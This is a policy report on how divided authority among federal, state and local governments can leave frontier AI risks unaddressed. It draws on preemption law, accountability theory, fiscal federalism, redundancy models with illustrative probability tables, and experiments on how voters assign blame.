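# Accountability gaps when AI risk decisions are spread across levels of government

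## Who decides about AI in a federal system, and what counts as an accountability gap

In a federal system, a constitution divides power between a national government and regional ones. In the United States, the regional governments are the fifty states, which create cities and counties and delegate some power to them. Federal, state and local governments all make decisions that affect AI. A county board may approve the data center where a company trains a model, a state may require the company to publish its safety plans, and the federal government decides which chips can be exported. The European Union divides authority between the Union and its member states in a comparable way, although it is not a federal state.

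The division matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them and the developer's revenue. A dangerous model can do harm far from where its developer trained it. An official at one level may therefore learn of a danger that only an official at another level can stop, and afterwards it may be unclear who should have acted. How often this happens, and whether divided authority is the cause, are open questions. These questions are as much political as legal. As the law professor David Rubenstein argues in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), Americans disagree about what AI policy should achieve, and federalism settles who decides when they disagree.

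### Three levels of government

The states hold the broadest authority. American lawyers call it the police power, meaning a state's general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) note in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress, that according to the Supreme Court the states have this general power and the federal government does not. Congress must rely on a power that the Constitution grants it, such as the power to regulate commerce among the states. The commerce power is almost certainly broad enough to cover AI models that companies sell nationwide, so the limits on Congress are mostly political.

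A state needs no such grant. Rubenstein expects most AI regulation to fall comfortably within the police power, and points out that federal law can displace state law but the absence of federal law cannot. Even where Congress has passed nothing, courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate commerce too heavily, under a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause, which the Supreme Court has recently narrowed.

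Cities and counties have a weaker legal position. In 1868 an Iowa judge set out the classic doctrine, now called Dillon's Rule after him, that a local government may do only what its state has authorised, explicitly or by necessary implication. Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge, answered in 1871 that municipalities have some inherent right to govern themselves. According to the National League of Cities' *Cities 101 delegation of power*, courts in four states followed Cooley for a while, until the US Supreme Court sided with Dillon in 1907.

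*Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907) shows how much municipalities depend on their states. Pennsylvania had passed a law that let neighbouring municipalities merge if a majority of all their voters, counted together, approved. Most voters in Allegheny opposed a merger with Pittsburgh, but Pittsburgh's voters carried the combined count. The Supreme Court let the result stand, reasoning that a state has supreme authority over its municipalities.

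Most states have since softened the rule through home rule, a grant in the state's constitution or statutes that lets a city or county pass laws on local matters without seeking permission each time. Home rule seldom protects a city from a determined state legislature. The textbook chapter *Intergovernmental Relationships* notes that state officials can override local ordinances simply because they prefer a different policy, and gives minimum wages, plastic bags and marijuana as examples. For AI, this means local governments mostly have authority over land and buildings. A county can often refuse a project over noise or traffic, but it is doubtful that it could refuse one because of what the model inside might later do, since it would need state authority to decide on that ground.

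### Preemption

When two levels of government have both made rules, the higher level can preempt, or displace, the lower level's law. Federal preemption of state law rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land".

Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. Two drafts that circulated in Congress in 2026 would have done this. A House draft would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws and given the federal government a new power to stop a model's release (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

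Courts can also infer preemption when Congress has not stated it explicitly. They find field preemption when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state rules. Adkins and colleagues list nuclear safety and locomotive equipment as examples. In such fields, federal law preempts a stricter state rule even if a company could easily obey both.

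Conflict preemption displaces a particular state rule when a company cannot comply with both it and federal law, or when the rule stands in the way of what Congress set out to achieve. The Supreme Court has found compliance impossible even where the company could have asked a federal regulator for permission to follow the state rule, or could have stopped selling the product. Conflict preemption can also displace state law that a statute's express preemption clause does not cover. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court held that federal car safety rules displaced injury claims under state law on this basis.

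Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police power unless it made that clear. The Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies to clauses that expressly preempt state law. A state legislature that passes an AI law today therefore cannot be sure how much of it would survive a later federal statute.

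A federal rule can set a floor, which is a minimum that lower governments may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents within fifteen days. A state could shorten the deadline to three days if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Congress can make its intent clear with a savings clause, which protects certain state laws from being overridden by the federal one.

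Preemption moves accountability to another level of government only if that level also takes on the work of regulating. The most troublesome arrangement is one in which federal law limits state rules but sets none of its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Congress declined in July 2025 to enact a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A moratorium alone would have taken power away from the states without requiring any federal agency to use its own.

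### What accountability requires

People often use "accountability" merely to praise institutions that behave well. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens set out to define the term precisely enough to check whether European Union institutions suffer from "accountability deficits", as critics complained.

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, which may be an official or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be legal penalties, but also a minister's loss of office or damage to an official's reputation. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act.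 But some consequence must be possible for the relationship to count as accountability rather than voluntary disclosure.

Several things often mistaken for accountability do not meet this definition. A published safety report makes an institution more transparent, but no particular body has to read it or can demand a better one. A public hearing before a decision gives residents a say, but nobody is explaining past conduct. Control is broader than accountability because a superior can direct a subordinate without asking for reasons.

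Accountability in this sense comes after a decision, but Bovens argues that it also shapes policy in advance because officials anticipate judgement. A minister who expects hard questions from parliament adjusts the policy beforehand. For the gravest AI risks, the first serious harm could be irreversible, so nearly all the value of accountability would have to come from this anticipation. Officials who expect no questions have little reason to make such adjustments.

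The same body can be a forum in one relationship and an actor in another. When a developer reports an incident to a state agency, the developer is the actor and the agency is the forum. When legislators later ask what the agency did with the report, the agency is the actor. Much writing on AI governance concerns the relationship between companies and regulators, but accountability gaps between levels of government arise in relationships like the one between the agency and the legislators.

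### Three tests and four ways to fail them

Suppose a model causes serious harm and a legislative committee summons the officials whose work touched on it. The officials could largely defeat the inquiry by replying that they did not know, or that they had no power to act. If either reply is true, the committee cannot fairly judge them for failing to act. When the conduct at issue is a failure to prevent harm, Bovens's relationship therefore has knowledge and the power to act as preconditions. Together with the relationship itself, these give three tests for any authority.

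Sight is what a government learns or could learn by demanding it. What it could learn counts because ignorance is a weak excuse for an agency that had the right to ask. Power is what the government can order, which may include refusing a permit, requiring a test or halting a release. Answerability concerns who can make the government explain itself, with consequences if the explanation is poor. Some scholars use the term more narrowly, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses it only for the first step, giving reasons. Under the definition here, a government that gives reasons to a body unable to judge them would not be answerable.

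An accountability gap is a risk for which no single government has the information, the legal power to act and a duty to answer for failing to act. It can arise in four ways.

The plainest accountability gap occurs when no government knows about a risk. If a developer discovers in internal testing that its model can carry out a damaging cyberattack, and no rule requires it to tell any government, federal, state and local officials can all truthfully say they did not know.

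In other cases, a government learns of a problem but has no power to act on it. A state office might receive a report that a model has behaved dangerously but lack the authority to order changes or withdrawal. A federal agency might have that authority but never see the report because it stays in the state's files. Both may happen in the same event, and the remedy could then be as simple as a duty to forward the report. Forwarding it achieves nothing if no government has the necessary power. The gap is a blind spot when information never reaches a government that could use it, whether because nobody collected it or because it stopped at the wrong office.

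Several governments may also know enough and have the authority to act, while none has to answer for inaction. Each can say, with some truth, that the matter belonged to another. Bovens discusses a version of this inside organisations as "the problem of many hands". So many people shape a policy, often leaving before its results appear, that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. Within one organisation, a forum can get around this by holding the organisation responsible as a whole, or by starting with the person at the top and letting that person deal with subordinates.

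Those remedies work less well across levels of government. A state can hold a city to account, because the city's powers come from the state. But a governor is not the president's subordinate, and a state legislature cannot discipline a federal agency. Only voters have authority over both the federal and state governments, and they judge each government on many things at once. Courts can settle which government has the legal authority, but that is different from judging whether it used the authority well.

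Bovens also describes the opposite difficulty, the problem of many eyes. One public body may face several forums that want different information and apply different standards. More oversight can then mean more conflicting demands, so the number of bodies overseeing an authority is a poor measure of whether it is accountable.

### Other explanations for the same failure

Whenever a risk is missed in a federal country, at least three explanations other than a failure of federalism are worth checking.

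There may have been no law at any level, which is a serious possibility for AI. Rubenstein notes that the Congress that sat from 2023 to the start of 2025 considered dozens of AI bills and enacted none that regulated AI in the private market. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still described federal AI governance as executive and voluntary, with binding rules coming from the states and from laws for particular sectors. A country with a single government and no AI statute would have the same gap. Federalism can still contribute to the lack of law, because legislators at one level may hold back if they expect another level to act or to override them. Evidence of that would count against the division of authority.

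The developer may have kept the information to itself. In that case, merging three governments into one would not give the merged government any more information unless it also gained a right to demand disclosure. But when one level of government holds information that another needs and does not pass it on, the division between them is part of the cause.

Officials may also have lacked the expertise to understand the information they had. A planning officer who receives a technical evaluation of a model may not be able to tell an alarming result from a routine one. Adkins and colleagues report that supporters of broad preemption argue that federal agencies concentrate scientific and technical knowledge that local officials and juries lack. Opponents answer that state and local regulation allows policy experiments and brings decisions closer to voters. But expertise depends on staff and money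 as well as level of government, and a federal agency without specialists would understand the evaluation no better.

One way to separate these causes is to ask whether a single government with sole authority would have done better, given the same law, developer disclosures and available expertise. If the risk would still have gone unnoticed or unaddressed, the division of authority was not the main cause. The case against the division is much stronger if a single government would have had both the warning and the power to act on it.

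An imagined government with sole authority over AI should be assumed to have the politics of a real one. President Biden's executive order on AI, the centrepiece of federal AI policy at the time, lasted about fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If the federal executive had held sole authority, no state could have adopted rules to replace the order. Rubenstein defends federalism partly because it keeps any one institution from having unchecked control over the future of AI. Sole authority would make it clearer whom to blame, but it would also prevent states from acting when the federal government does not.

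### The decisions behind one training site

Many of these authorities make decisions about a large data centre for training frontier models. Public bodies review land use, electricity and air pollution, and can refuse approval or impose conditions, but they were set up to judge physical effects. A model's dangerous capabilities, if it has any, usually become measurable only after the site is running.

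By then most of the remaining decisions belong to the developer. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register in June 2026, provides for voluntary early federal access to some models. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause under which the relevant section may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House completed the testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system despite that clause, and found it still unclear in October which models the framework covers and who may read it.

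| Decision | Who takes it in the United States |
|---|---|
| Land: zoning and building permits | Local government, under powers that the state grants |
| Power: supply and grid connection | Utilities and state regulators, with federal rules for interstate transmission |
| Air permit: generators and turbines | Usually a state or regional air agency, under federal standards |
| Chips: purchase and export | The developer for a purchase within the country; the federal government for exports |
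| Model testing | The developer, with voluntary federal access; some states require a published safety framework |
| Release | The developer; the June 2026 order creates no mandatory federal licence |

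## Theory: when dividing authority weakens oversight and when it strengthens it

Scholars had studied divided authority for decades before frontier AI existed, mostly in taxation, pollution and public services. Economists ask which level of government should take on a task, and tend to assume that the chosen level will do it. Some legal scholars respond that when several governments could act on a problem, each has reason to leave it alone. Others, borrowing from engineering, argue that overlapping authorities catch each other's mistakes. Each view holds under some conditions, so how well it applies to frontier AI depends on whether those conditions are met.

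### Matching a task to a level of government

The economic theory is known as fiscal federalism. In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, Oates (2002) suggests assigning a task to the lowest level of government whose territory includes both the task's benefits and costs. He stresses that this guideline is a starting point, not a firm principle.

The guideline grew out of his decentralisation theorem of 1972. The theorem concerns services whose benefits stay in one area, such as street lighting. It assumes that people in different places want different amounts, that a central government would supply the same amount everywhere, and that central supply would be no cheaper. Under those conditions, giving each place the amount that suits it leaves people at least as well off as any uniform amount would, and usually better off.

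This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so most of the debate has been about those assumptions. Critics have asked why a central government would have to treat every place alike. Oates replies that a central agency rarely knows what people in each locality want, and that even if it did, political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to act on that knowledge.

The guideline supports a county's authority over a data center's noise and traffic, but not over the model. If a model helps someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, the victims could live anywhere, so no state is large enough to contain the harm, and strictly speaking neither is the United States. Economists use the term "spillovers" for the harms or benefits that one government's decision has for people outside its borders.

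Spillovers can lead a state to reject a rule that would benefit the country as a whole. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $10 billion of expected harm nationwide and cost $2 billion, all borne by the state where the developers are based. If 12% of the benefit falls in that state, roughly California's share of the US population, its residents gain $1.2 billion and pay $2 billion. A legislature that counts only the effects on its own residents will reject the rule, and the country will lose a net benefit of $8 billion. The state would adopt the rule only if more than 20% of the benefit fell there.

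A state that hosts no developer has the opposite incentive. Suppose an equally large state can bind developers elsewhere by setting conditions for selling to its residents, and is considering a rule that costs developers the same $2 billion but prevents only $1 billion of harm nationwide. Its residents gain $120 million and pay almost nothing, so it adopts the rule even though the country ends up $1 billion worse off. Spillovers can therefore make state rules too strict as well as too lax.

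The example assumes that everyone knows the figures and that states make no deals. In the first case the rest of the country gains $8.8 billion, so the other states could pay the host state $1 billion to adopt the rule and everyone would be better off. But dozens of states would have to agree on who pays, and each would prefer that the others pay. Congress is the usual place to settle such a bargain, so the strength of the argument for national rules depends on how likely Congress is to pass them.

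A related fear is a "race to the bottom", in which states compete for business by weakening their rules. Oates finds little evidence for one. In the 1980s the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states, and the handful of studies of that period found no fall in spending on pollution control and no decline in environmental quality. Some states even tightened their standards. It is unclear how far this applies to AI. Residents can often see or smell local pollution and punish a state government that tolerates it. The harm from a lax AI rule would fall mostly on people outside the state, and it might not be visible until a disaster.

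*Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that larger spillovers can weaken the case for central control when local governments would provide more of a service than the central government would, because each place also benefits from what its neighbours provide. For AI, this would apply if several states regulated strictly but Congress would regulate weakly. People in the other states would also benefit from the strict rules.

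Subsidiarity is the legal counterpart of Oates's guideline. Under the EU treaties, the Union may act outside the fields reserved to it only if member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the Union can do better because of the action's scale or effects. Germany's constitution similarly lets the federation legislate on certain shared subjects only so far as a national rule is necessary for listed purposes. According to *Subsidiarity and Judicial Review in German Federalism*, a constitutional court ruling on a geriatric nursing law clarified whether judges can enforce this condition. The US Congress does not have to show that the states would do worse before legislating.

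Subsidiarity requires the higher level of government to justify acting, but it does not require the lower level to act when the higher one stays out. A country could therefore follow the principle faithfully and still have accountability gaps. The economic models have a similar limit, because they determine which level should do a task but not whether anyone must answer for neglecting it. They also offer little insight into cities. *On the Optimal Allocation of Responsibilities* notes that most of them contain only two levels of government, although an OECD survey of 135 countries found that 72% have at least three.

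### Applying the economics to AI

*AI Regulation*, an unfinished working paper by Aubrecht and Kovač, compares the United States with the European Union using a framework from the law-and-economics scholar Van den Bergh. Decentralised rules can fit local preferences, draw on local information and let governments learn from each other's experiments. Central rules can take account of harm that crosses borders, spread the cost of regulating over more people and stop states from undercutting one another.

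Aubrecht and Kovač treat the EU as mostly centralised and the United States as mostly decentralised. The EU's AI Act sets common rules that member states can add to only within limits. Neither label fits completely, since military AI, for example, is a federal matter in the United States but a national one in Europe. They expect the American arrangement to produce more innovation and more regulatory experiments, but also more cross-border harm and a greater risk of rare, very large losses. They recommend a "smart mix" for both, in which the EU would concentrate on the most dangerous uses and leave more to its member states, while the United States would add limited federal rules for the gravest risks.

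The comparison is qualitative and does not measure spillovers. Two of the advantages it lists for decentralisation also look weak for frontier models. A state government probably knows more than Washington about how local farms or schools use AI, but not about what an unreleased model can do, because that information starts with the developer. It may also be hard to learn from state experiments, because if a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year, a state with poor rules may look as successful as one with good rules for a long time.

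The argument about costs is stronger. Monitoring advanced models takes expensive tools and constant updating, which fifty states would struggle to duplicate. Aubrecht and Kovač also argue that governments will produce too little information when each considers only its own benefit. A state that investigates a model bears the whole cost, while every other state can use the findings, so each state may investigate less than would be worthwhile for the country. Risks can then go unnoticed even if no developer hides anything.

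Lawsuits could supply some of the missing information, since they bring facts about harm into open court. But Aubrecht and Kovač point out that AI companies' terms of use often require disputes to go to private arbitration, quoting OpenAI's as an example.

Their survey of state laws also complicates the example of the host state. They count four states with comprehensive AI laws in October 2025, including California, home to several leading developers. The California statute they describe mostly requires companies to mark AI-generated content and offer tools for detecting it, with penalties of $5,000 per violation. The statute is poor evidence that a host state would accept a rule costing billions, but it does suggest that legislators there respond to more than the developers' costs.

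### Why each government may wait for another

In the tragedy of the commons, herders who share a pasture overgraze it because each keeps the gain from an extra cow but shares the damage. The law professor Buzbee describes a "regulatory commons" in which several regulators could address a shared problem, and the result is too little regulation.

Buzbee's explanation is based on the rewards that officials can expect. An official who takes on a widely dispersed problem spends money and political capital on it. Other regulators outside the official's control may undo the work or make it ineffective, so there may be little success to take credit for. Doing nothing is safer, because nobody is likely to blame one regulator among many for a situation that already existed. Buzbee therefore expects such officials to be especially reluctant to depart from the status quo.

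This would explain accountability gaps in which several governments know enough and have the power to act, but none does. The theory is hard to test because governments also leave problems alone when they judge them minor or when industry has lobbied them, and inaction looks the same from outside whatever the cause.

The volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985, is a simple model of waiting for someone else to act. Suppose *n* governments all know of a danger, and any one of them can remove it at a cost *c* to itself. If at least one does, each government receives a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. If none acts, none receives anything. They decide simultaneously, without consulting each other.

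Each government would rather act than let the danger stand, but would most like another government to act instead. If all of them behave alike, the stable outcome is for each to act with some probability. Let *q* be the probability that a given government does not act. Acting yields *b* − *c* for certain. Waiting yields *b* unless all the others wait too, so its average yield is *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). The outcome is stable only when acting and waiting have the same average yield, so *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. The probability that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

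A sole government would always act, since *b* exceeds *c*. If the cost is, for example, a fifth of the benefit, two governments would each act 80% of the time, and nobody would act 4% of the time. With five, each would act only about a third of the time, and the chance that nobody acts would rise to about 13%.

In practice *b* includes the blame that an official avoids by acting, and Buzbee's argument implies that this blame shrinks when more governments share it. With five governments, halving *b* would raise the chance that nobody acts from 13% to about 32%.

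Unlike the players in the game, real governments can talk to each other, wait to see what others do, and differ in how much they would lose by acting. The game also has other stable outcomes, in which one particular government always acts and the rest rely on it. A law that names the responsible government can bring about such an outcome without taking power from the others. Assigning the duty clearly may therefore be enough to keep governments from waiting for each other, even if their authority stays divided.

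Divided authority can also cause the reverse problem. When many parties each hold a right to block the use of something, it may go unused, which property scholars call an anticommons. Wiseman applies both ideas to land suited to renewable energy and argues for regional governance of it. The same project can face too many vetoes on one question and too little attention to another. For example, a dozen bodies could have the power to delay construction of an AI training site while none was responsible for examining the model.

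### Why overlapping authorities may be safer

Political scientists have also defended duplication. Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) begins with an emergency landing he experienced as a passenger. The rudder had malfunctioned, but the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Landau observes that a commercial airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". Administrators, by contrast, usually regard two agencies with the same job as waste.

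Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military procurement, quotes Landau's central claim that adding a little redundancy makes a system disproportionately more reliable. It also says a single organisation may not know it is performing badly. The US Defense Department was paying an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch, and according to the post it took a competitor, SpaceX, to show that a launch could cost under $100 million. A sole AI regulator would likewise have nobody to compare itself with.

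Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren had made a related case in 1961 about American metropolitan areas, where reformers wanted to merge a confusing mass of cities, counties and special districts. They called such an arrangement polycentric, meaning that it has many formally independent centres of decision. They argued that it could work as a coherent system if the governments took each other into account, made agreements and had some way to settle conflicts, which had to be checked in each case. For AI, this means that the number of authorities matters less than whether they coordinate, for example by a state agency passing its incident reports to a federal one.

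Suppose three overseers with overlapping authority work independently, and each catches a given danger 60% of the time. Each misses it 40% of the time, but all three miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). These numbers are again illustrative, and the result holds only if any one overseer can stop the danger alone.

Division makes oversight worse if the three must agree, or if a warning has to pass through three offices in turn, each of which may fail to pass it on. Acquisition Talk gives the extreme case of a 100-step process in which each step works 99% of the time, but the whole process succeeds only about 37% of the time.

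Easy blocking has its own price. Bednar (2012), in *Redundancy*, makes this point about the safeguards that keep governments in a federation within their powers. Safeguards that react too rarely invite abuse, and those that react too often cause frustration. Suppose that each of the three overseers also raises a false alarm about 10% of harmless models. The rule for combining their judgements then matters as much as their number:

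| Who can stop a release | Dangerous models that get through | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three governments | 6.4% | 27% |
| Two of three together | 35% | 2.8% |
| Only all three together | 78% | 0.1% |

A society that fears an irreversible disaster might accept the false alarms in the top row, but one that expects large benefits from AI might not.

Overseers may also work less hard when they know that others are watching. This volunteer's dilemma can cancel the advantage of redundancy. If each of three overseers catches only 26% of dangers because it relies on the other two, together they do no better than a single overseer who catches 60%.

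### When the overseers fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are unrelated. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how aviation engineers learned this. A Boeing 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and before 1982 the industry thought the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any indication of it as an instrument fault. In June of that year, a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and the ash stopped all four engines. They restarted only after the aircraft had lost height and left the cloud.

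The Ariane 5 rocket's backup guidance computer had the same flaw as the main one. On the rocket's maiden flight in 1996, the main computer produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to the backup, which failed the same way a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a NASA conference paper, states the general rule that redundancy cannot push the chance of total failure below the chance of a failure that all the parts share. When shared failures are significant, using more than two or three identical units usually adds little.

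In AI oversight, the most likely shared cause of failure is the developer's own report on its model. Suppose the three overseers all rely on that report, and it omits the danger 30% of the time. When the report mentions the danger, all three still miss it 6.4% of the time, as before. When the report omits it, they all miss it. Together they miss it in 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.064 of cases, or about 34%, more than five times the figure for independent overseers. The result is the same whether the developer concealed the danger or never tested for it.

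Jones recommends diverse components and separation, so that one event cannot disable everything. Here, that would mean giving some overseers their own sources, such as inspections, whistleblowers or independent tests. In the example, if one of the three had its own source and still caught 60% of dangers, the joint miss rate would fall from 34% to about 16%. Adding seven more governments that read the same report would lower the rate only from 34% to 30%.

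Downer also warns that a backup can fail unnoticed while idle. In 1995 the US aviation regulator criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because a backup part could break without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster. An emergency power over AI that an agency never uses could fail similarly if the staff who understood it left before the agency needed it.

The next table compares the effects, using the same illustrative numbers. The last column assumes that all the governments already know about the danger.

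| Number of governments | All miss the danger, independent sources | All miss it, one shared report | Nobody acts on a known danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 58% | 0% |
| 2 | 16% | 41% | 4% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 34% | 9% |
| 5 | 1% | 31% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 30% | 17% |

If a government that notices the danger tells all the others, the last two columns can be combined into an overall chance of failure. It falls from 58% with one government to about 40% with three, stays there with five and rises slightly to 42% with ten. On these assumptions, some division of authority is clearly better than none, but adding a fourth or fifth government makes almost no difference and helps far less than a fuller report would.

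That conclusion could reverse if developers' reports were nearly complete and officials expected little blame for waiting. A single government could then do better than several. It takes evidence rather than theory to establish how often reports omit dangers, whether agencies have other sources of information, and how much officials stand to lose by doing nothing. That loss depends largely on whom voters blame when several governments could have acted.

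## Experiments on whom people blame when governments share responsibility

An official who ignores a danger risks little if voters later blame someone else. Political scientists have tested how people assign blame when several governments share a task, mostly in cases involving disasters and ordinary public services. Their results suggest that people often blame officials based on party, but judge better when told what each official was responsible for.

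### Blame after Hurricane Katrina

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, federal, state and local officials blamed one another for the slow response. In May 2006, Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked Americans to rank seven public officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and property damage. Some respondents saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles, and some saw both. The sample was 397 adults from across the country, according to *Assigning Blame* (2006), a description of the survey by START, a terrorism research consortium.

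Party labels led people to blame officials of the opposing party, while job titles led them to make what Malhotra and Kuo call more principled judgements, based on what each official was supposed to do.

The experiment divided 397 people among several versions of the question, so each group was small. It also could not test whether anyone's ranking was correct, because experts disagree about the causes too. In *Is Federalism the Reason for Policy Failure in Hurricane Katrina?*, Birkland and Waterman traced only some of the failures to federalism. They also pointed to a national focus on homeland security that had drawn attention away from natural hazards.

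In *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, Malhotra (2008) found that telling people which posts officials held changed Republicans' and Democrats' views in the same direction. He was testing whether job titles could make partisanship worse. If the two parties disagree about what the federal government should do, this information might lead each side to blame the level of government it already distrusted.

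In a real crisis, voters learn who is responsible for what partly from politicians who want to avoid blame. *Shifting the Blame* (Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues, 2008) examined how national politicians tried to blame the state for the slow response to Hurricane Katrina. People who followed the coverage closely were more likely to believe that the state's failure to call for help had greatly delayed federal aid. This link was strongest among Republicans, whose party held the presidency. However, people chose how much coverage to follow, so the coverage may not have caused the belief.

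Boin, 't Hart and colleagues (2010), in *Leadership Style, Crisis Response and Blame Management*, found instead that George W. Bush received most of the blame and that his attempts to deflect it made things worse. Both accounts can be right, since an argument may persuade a president's supporters and still damage him with everyone else.

The wording of a question can also change who appears to get the most blame. *Katrina Polling*, a Mystery Pollster blog post on the early surveys, quotes a Gallup question on who was most responsible for the problems in New Orleans. State and local officials came first with 25%, ahead of federal agencies with 18% and Bush with 13%. But the two federal answers add up to 31%, so a pollster who had combined them would have reported that Americans blamed the federal government most. The other 44% said that no one was really to blame or gave no answer.

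### Clarity of responsibility

Political scientists use the term "clarity of responsibility" for how easily voters can tell who is responsible for an outcome. *Attributing responsibility in devolved contexts* (León and Orriols, 2019) traces this research to a 1993 study by Powell and Whitten. Researchers since then have scored countries on features that divide power, such as coalition governments, second legislative chambers and federalism, and found that economic conditions affect votes less where responsibility is less clear. Voter confusion would explain this result, but most of these researchers inferred the confusion from election results without asking voters whom they held responsible.

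Surveys that ask people which level of government is responsible for what have produced mixed results. León and Orriols cite work by Cutler on Canada and by León on Spain in which people struggled to separate national from regional responsibilities, particularly where the two levels' tasks were intertwined. They also cite studies by Johns and by Rudolph in which people identified the right level fairly accurately.

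Their own experiment suggests that people can know in general which government is responsible and still abandon that answer when the news is bad for their party. In the week before the 2015 British general election, they surveyed 2,108 people, about 700 each in England, Scotland and Wales. Some read that experts thought health care in their nation had worsened over the past year, and others read that it had improved. All respondents then rated responsibility for the results on a scale from 1 (entirely the regional authorities) to 7 (entirely the UK government). Scotland and Wales had run their own health services since 1999, and respondents there who saw neither message tended to hold the regional government more responsible than respondents in England did.

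Supporters of the party governing Scotland placed responsibility 1.5 points further towards London after bad news than after good news. In Wales the shift was about 1.6 points. Both shifts are about a quarter of the scale's range of six points. Supporters of the parties governing in London showed no statistically significant shift in the other direction. People who knew more about politics were more likely to place responsibility correctly.

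Health care is a familiar service, and an election campaign makes party loyalties stronger than usual, so these effects may differ in size elsewhere. Most Welsh respondents and almost half of the Scots already thought health care was getting worse, so they may not have believed the good news.

*Ambiguous Attribution* (Alonso, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a perfectly rational voter could behave the same way, so such results do not prove that partisans reason badly. Suppose a voter thinks the state and federal governments are equally likely to have been responsible for a service. She expects the government run by her own party to perform badly 20% of the time and the one run by the other party 60% of the time. If the service fails, the chance that the other party's government was responsible is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If it succeeds, the chance that her own party's government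 was responsible is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. A supporter of the other party with the opposite expectations would reach the opposite conclusions from the same facts.

Alonso and colleagues found this pattern in a survey about public health care, except where one party ran both the regional and the central government. Telling people the official quality of the service made their views on who was responsible more partisan.

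When laws require AI developers to report incidents, voters can learn from a published report that a model behaved dangerously. But if it is unclear which government should have prevented this, Republicans and Democrats may each become more certain that the other party's officials failed.

### Late trains and confused passengers

Information about responsibilities had a more useful effect in de Benedictis-Kessner's *How Attribution Inhibits Accountability* (2018). He used fare records and train delays to work out how good each passenger's service had been, and linked this to their answers in opinion surveys. Passengers noticed the difference between good and bad service, but it did not affect their opinion of the government. When he told passengers which parts of government were responsible, their experience of the trains did affect their opinion.

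The study is unusual because it measures both what happened to each person and what they believed. But the passengers received a clear explanation from a neutral source just before they gave their opinion. Voters rarely get such an explanation, and the effect might fade before an election.

In *Has the T hit bottom?* (2022), a Harvard Gazette interview about Boston's transit authority, de Benedictis-Kessner said that most people do not know which of their elected officials is responsible for poor service and often blame the wrong ones. A poll by WBUR (2019), a Boston radio station, suggests that this confusion is limited. WBUR asked who was ultimately most responsible for transportation in the region, including roads. In all, 70% chose state government, but they split almost evenly between the legislature (38%) and the governor (32%). Another 7% chose Boston's mayor. The question did not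 mention the transit authority or the federal government, which some respondents might otherwise have chosen.

### How officials pass on blame

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit. If so, they have reason to keep responsibilities unclear and to blame another level of government when something goes wrong.

van der Voet and Rimkutė (2022), in *A behavioral view on responsibility attribution in multi-level governance*, tested this on 1,086 Dutch councillors. Dutch municipalities had run youth care since 2015 with money from the national government, and all the councillors came from places that had overspent. Some saw how far their own municipality had exceeded its budget or the spending of similar municipalities, and others saw no such figures. Each councillor then divided 100 points among the national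 government, the municipality and the care providers, according to how much influence each had over the finances.

Councillors who did not see the figures gave the national government about 47 or 48 points. Those who learned how far their municipality had exceeded its own budget gave the national government 7 points more, and took most of them from the municipality. Those who learned that their municipality had done worse than similar places gave the national government 5 points more.

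Councillors whose parties belonged to the national coalition usually protected it. In the group that saw the comparison with its own budget, they gave the national government 41 points without the figures, while other councillors gave it 53. With the figures, the two scores were 52 and 57, so the bad news removed most of the difference. Some of the blame placed on the national government may be fair and not evasive. It had cut the budget by an estimated 15% when it handed over the task, so a councillor could reasonably conclude from overspending that the budget was too small. Only about 15% of the councillors the researchers contacted completed the survey.

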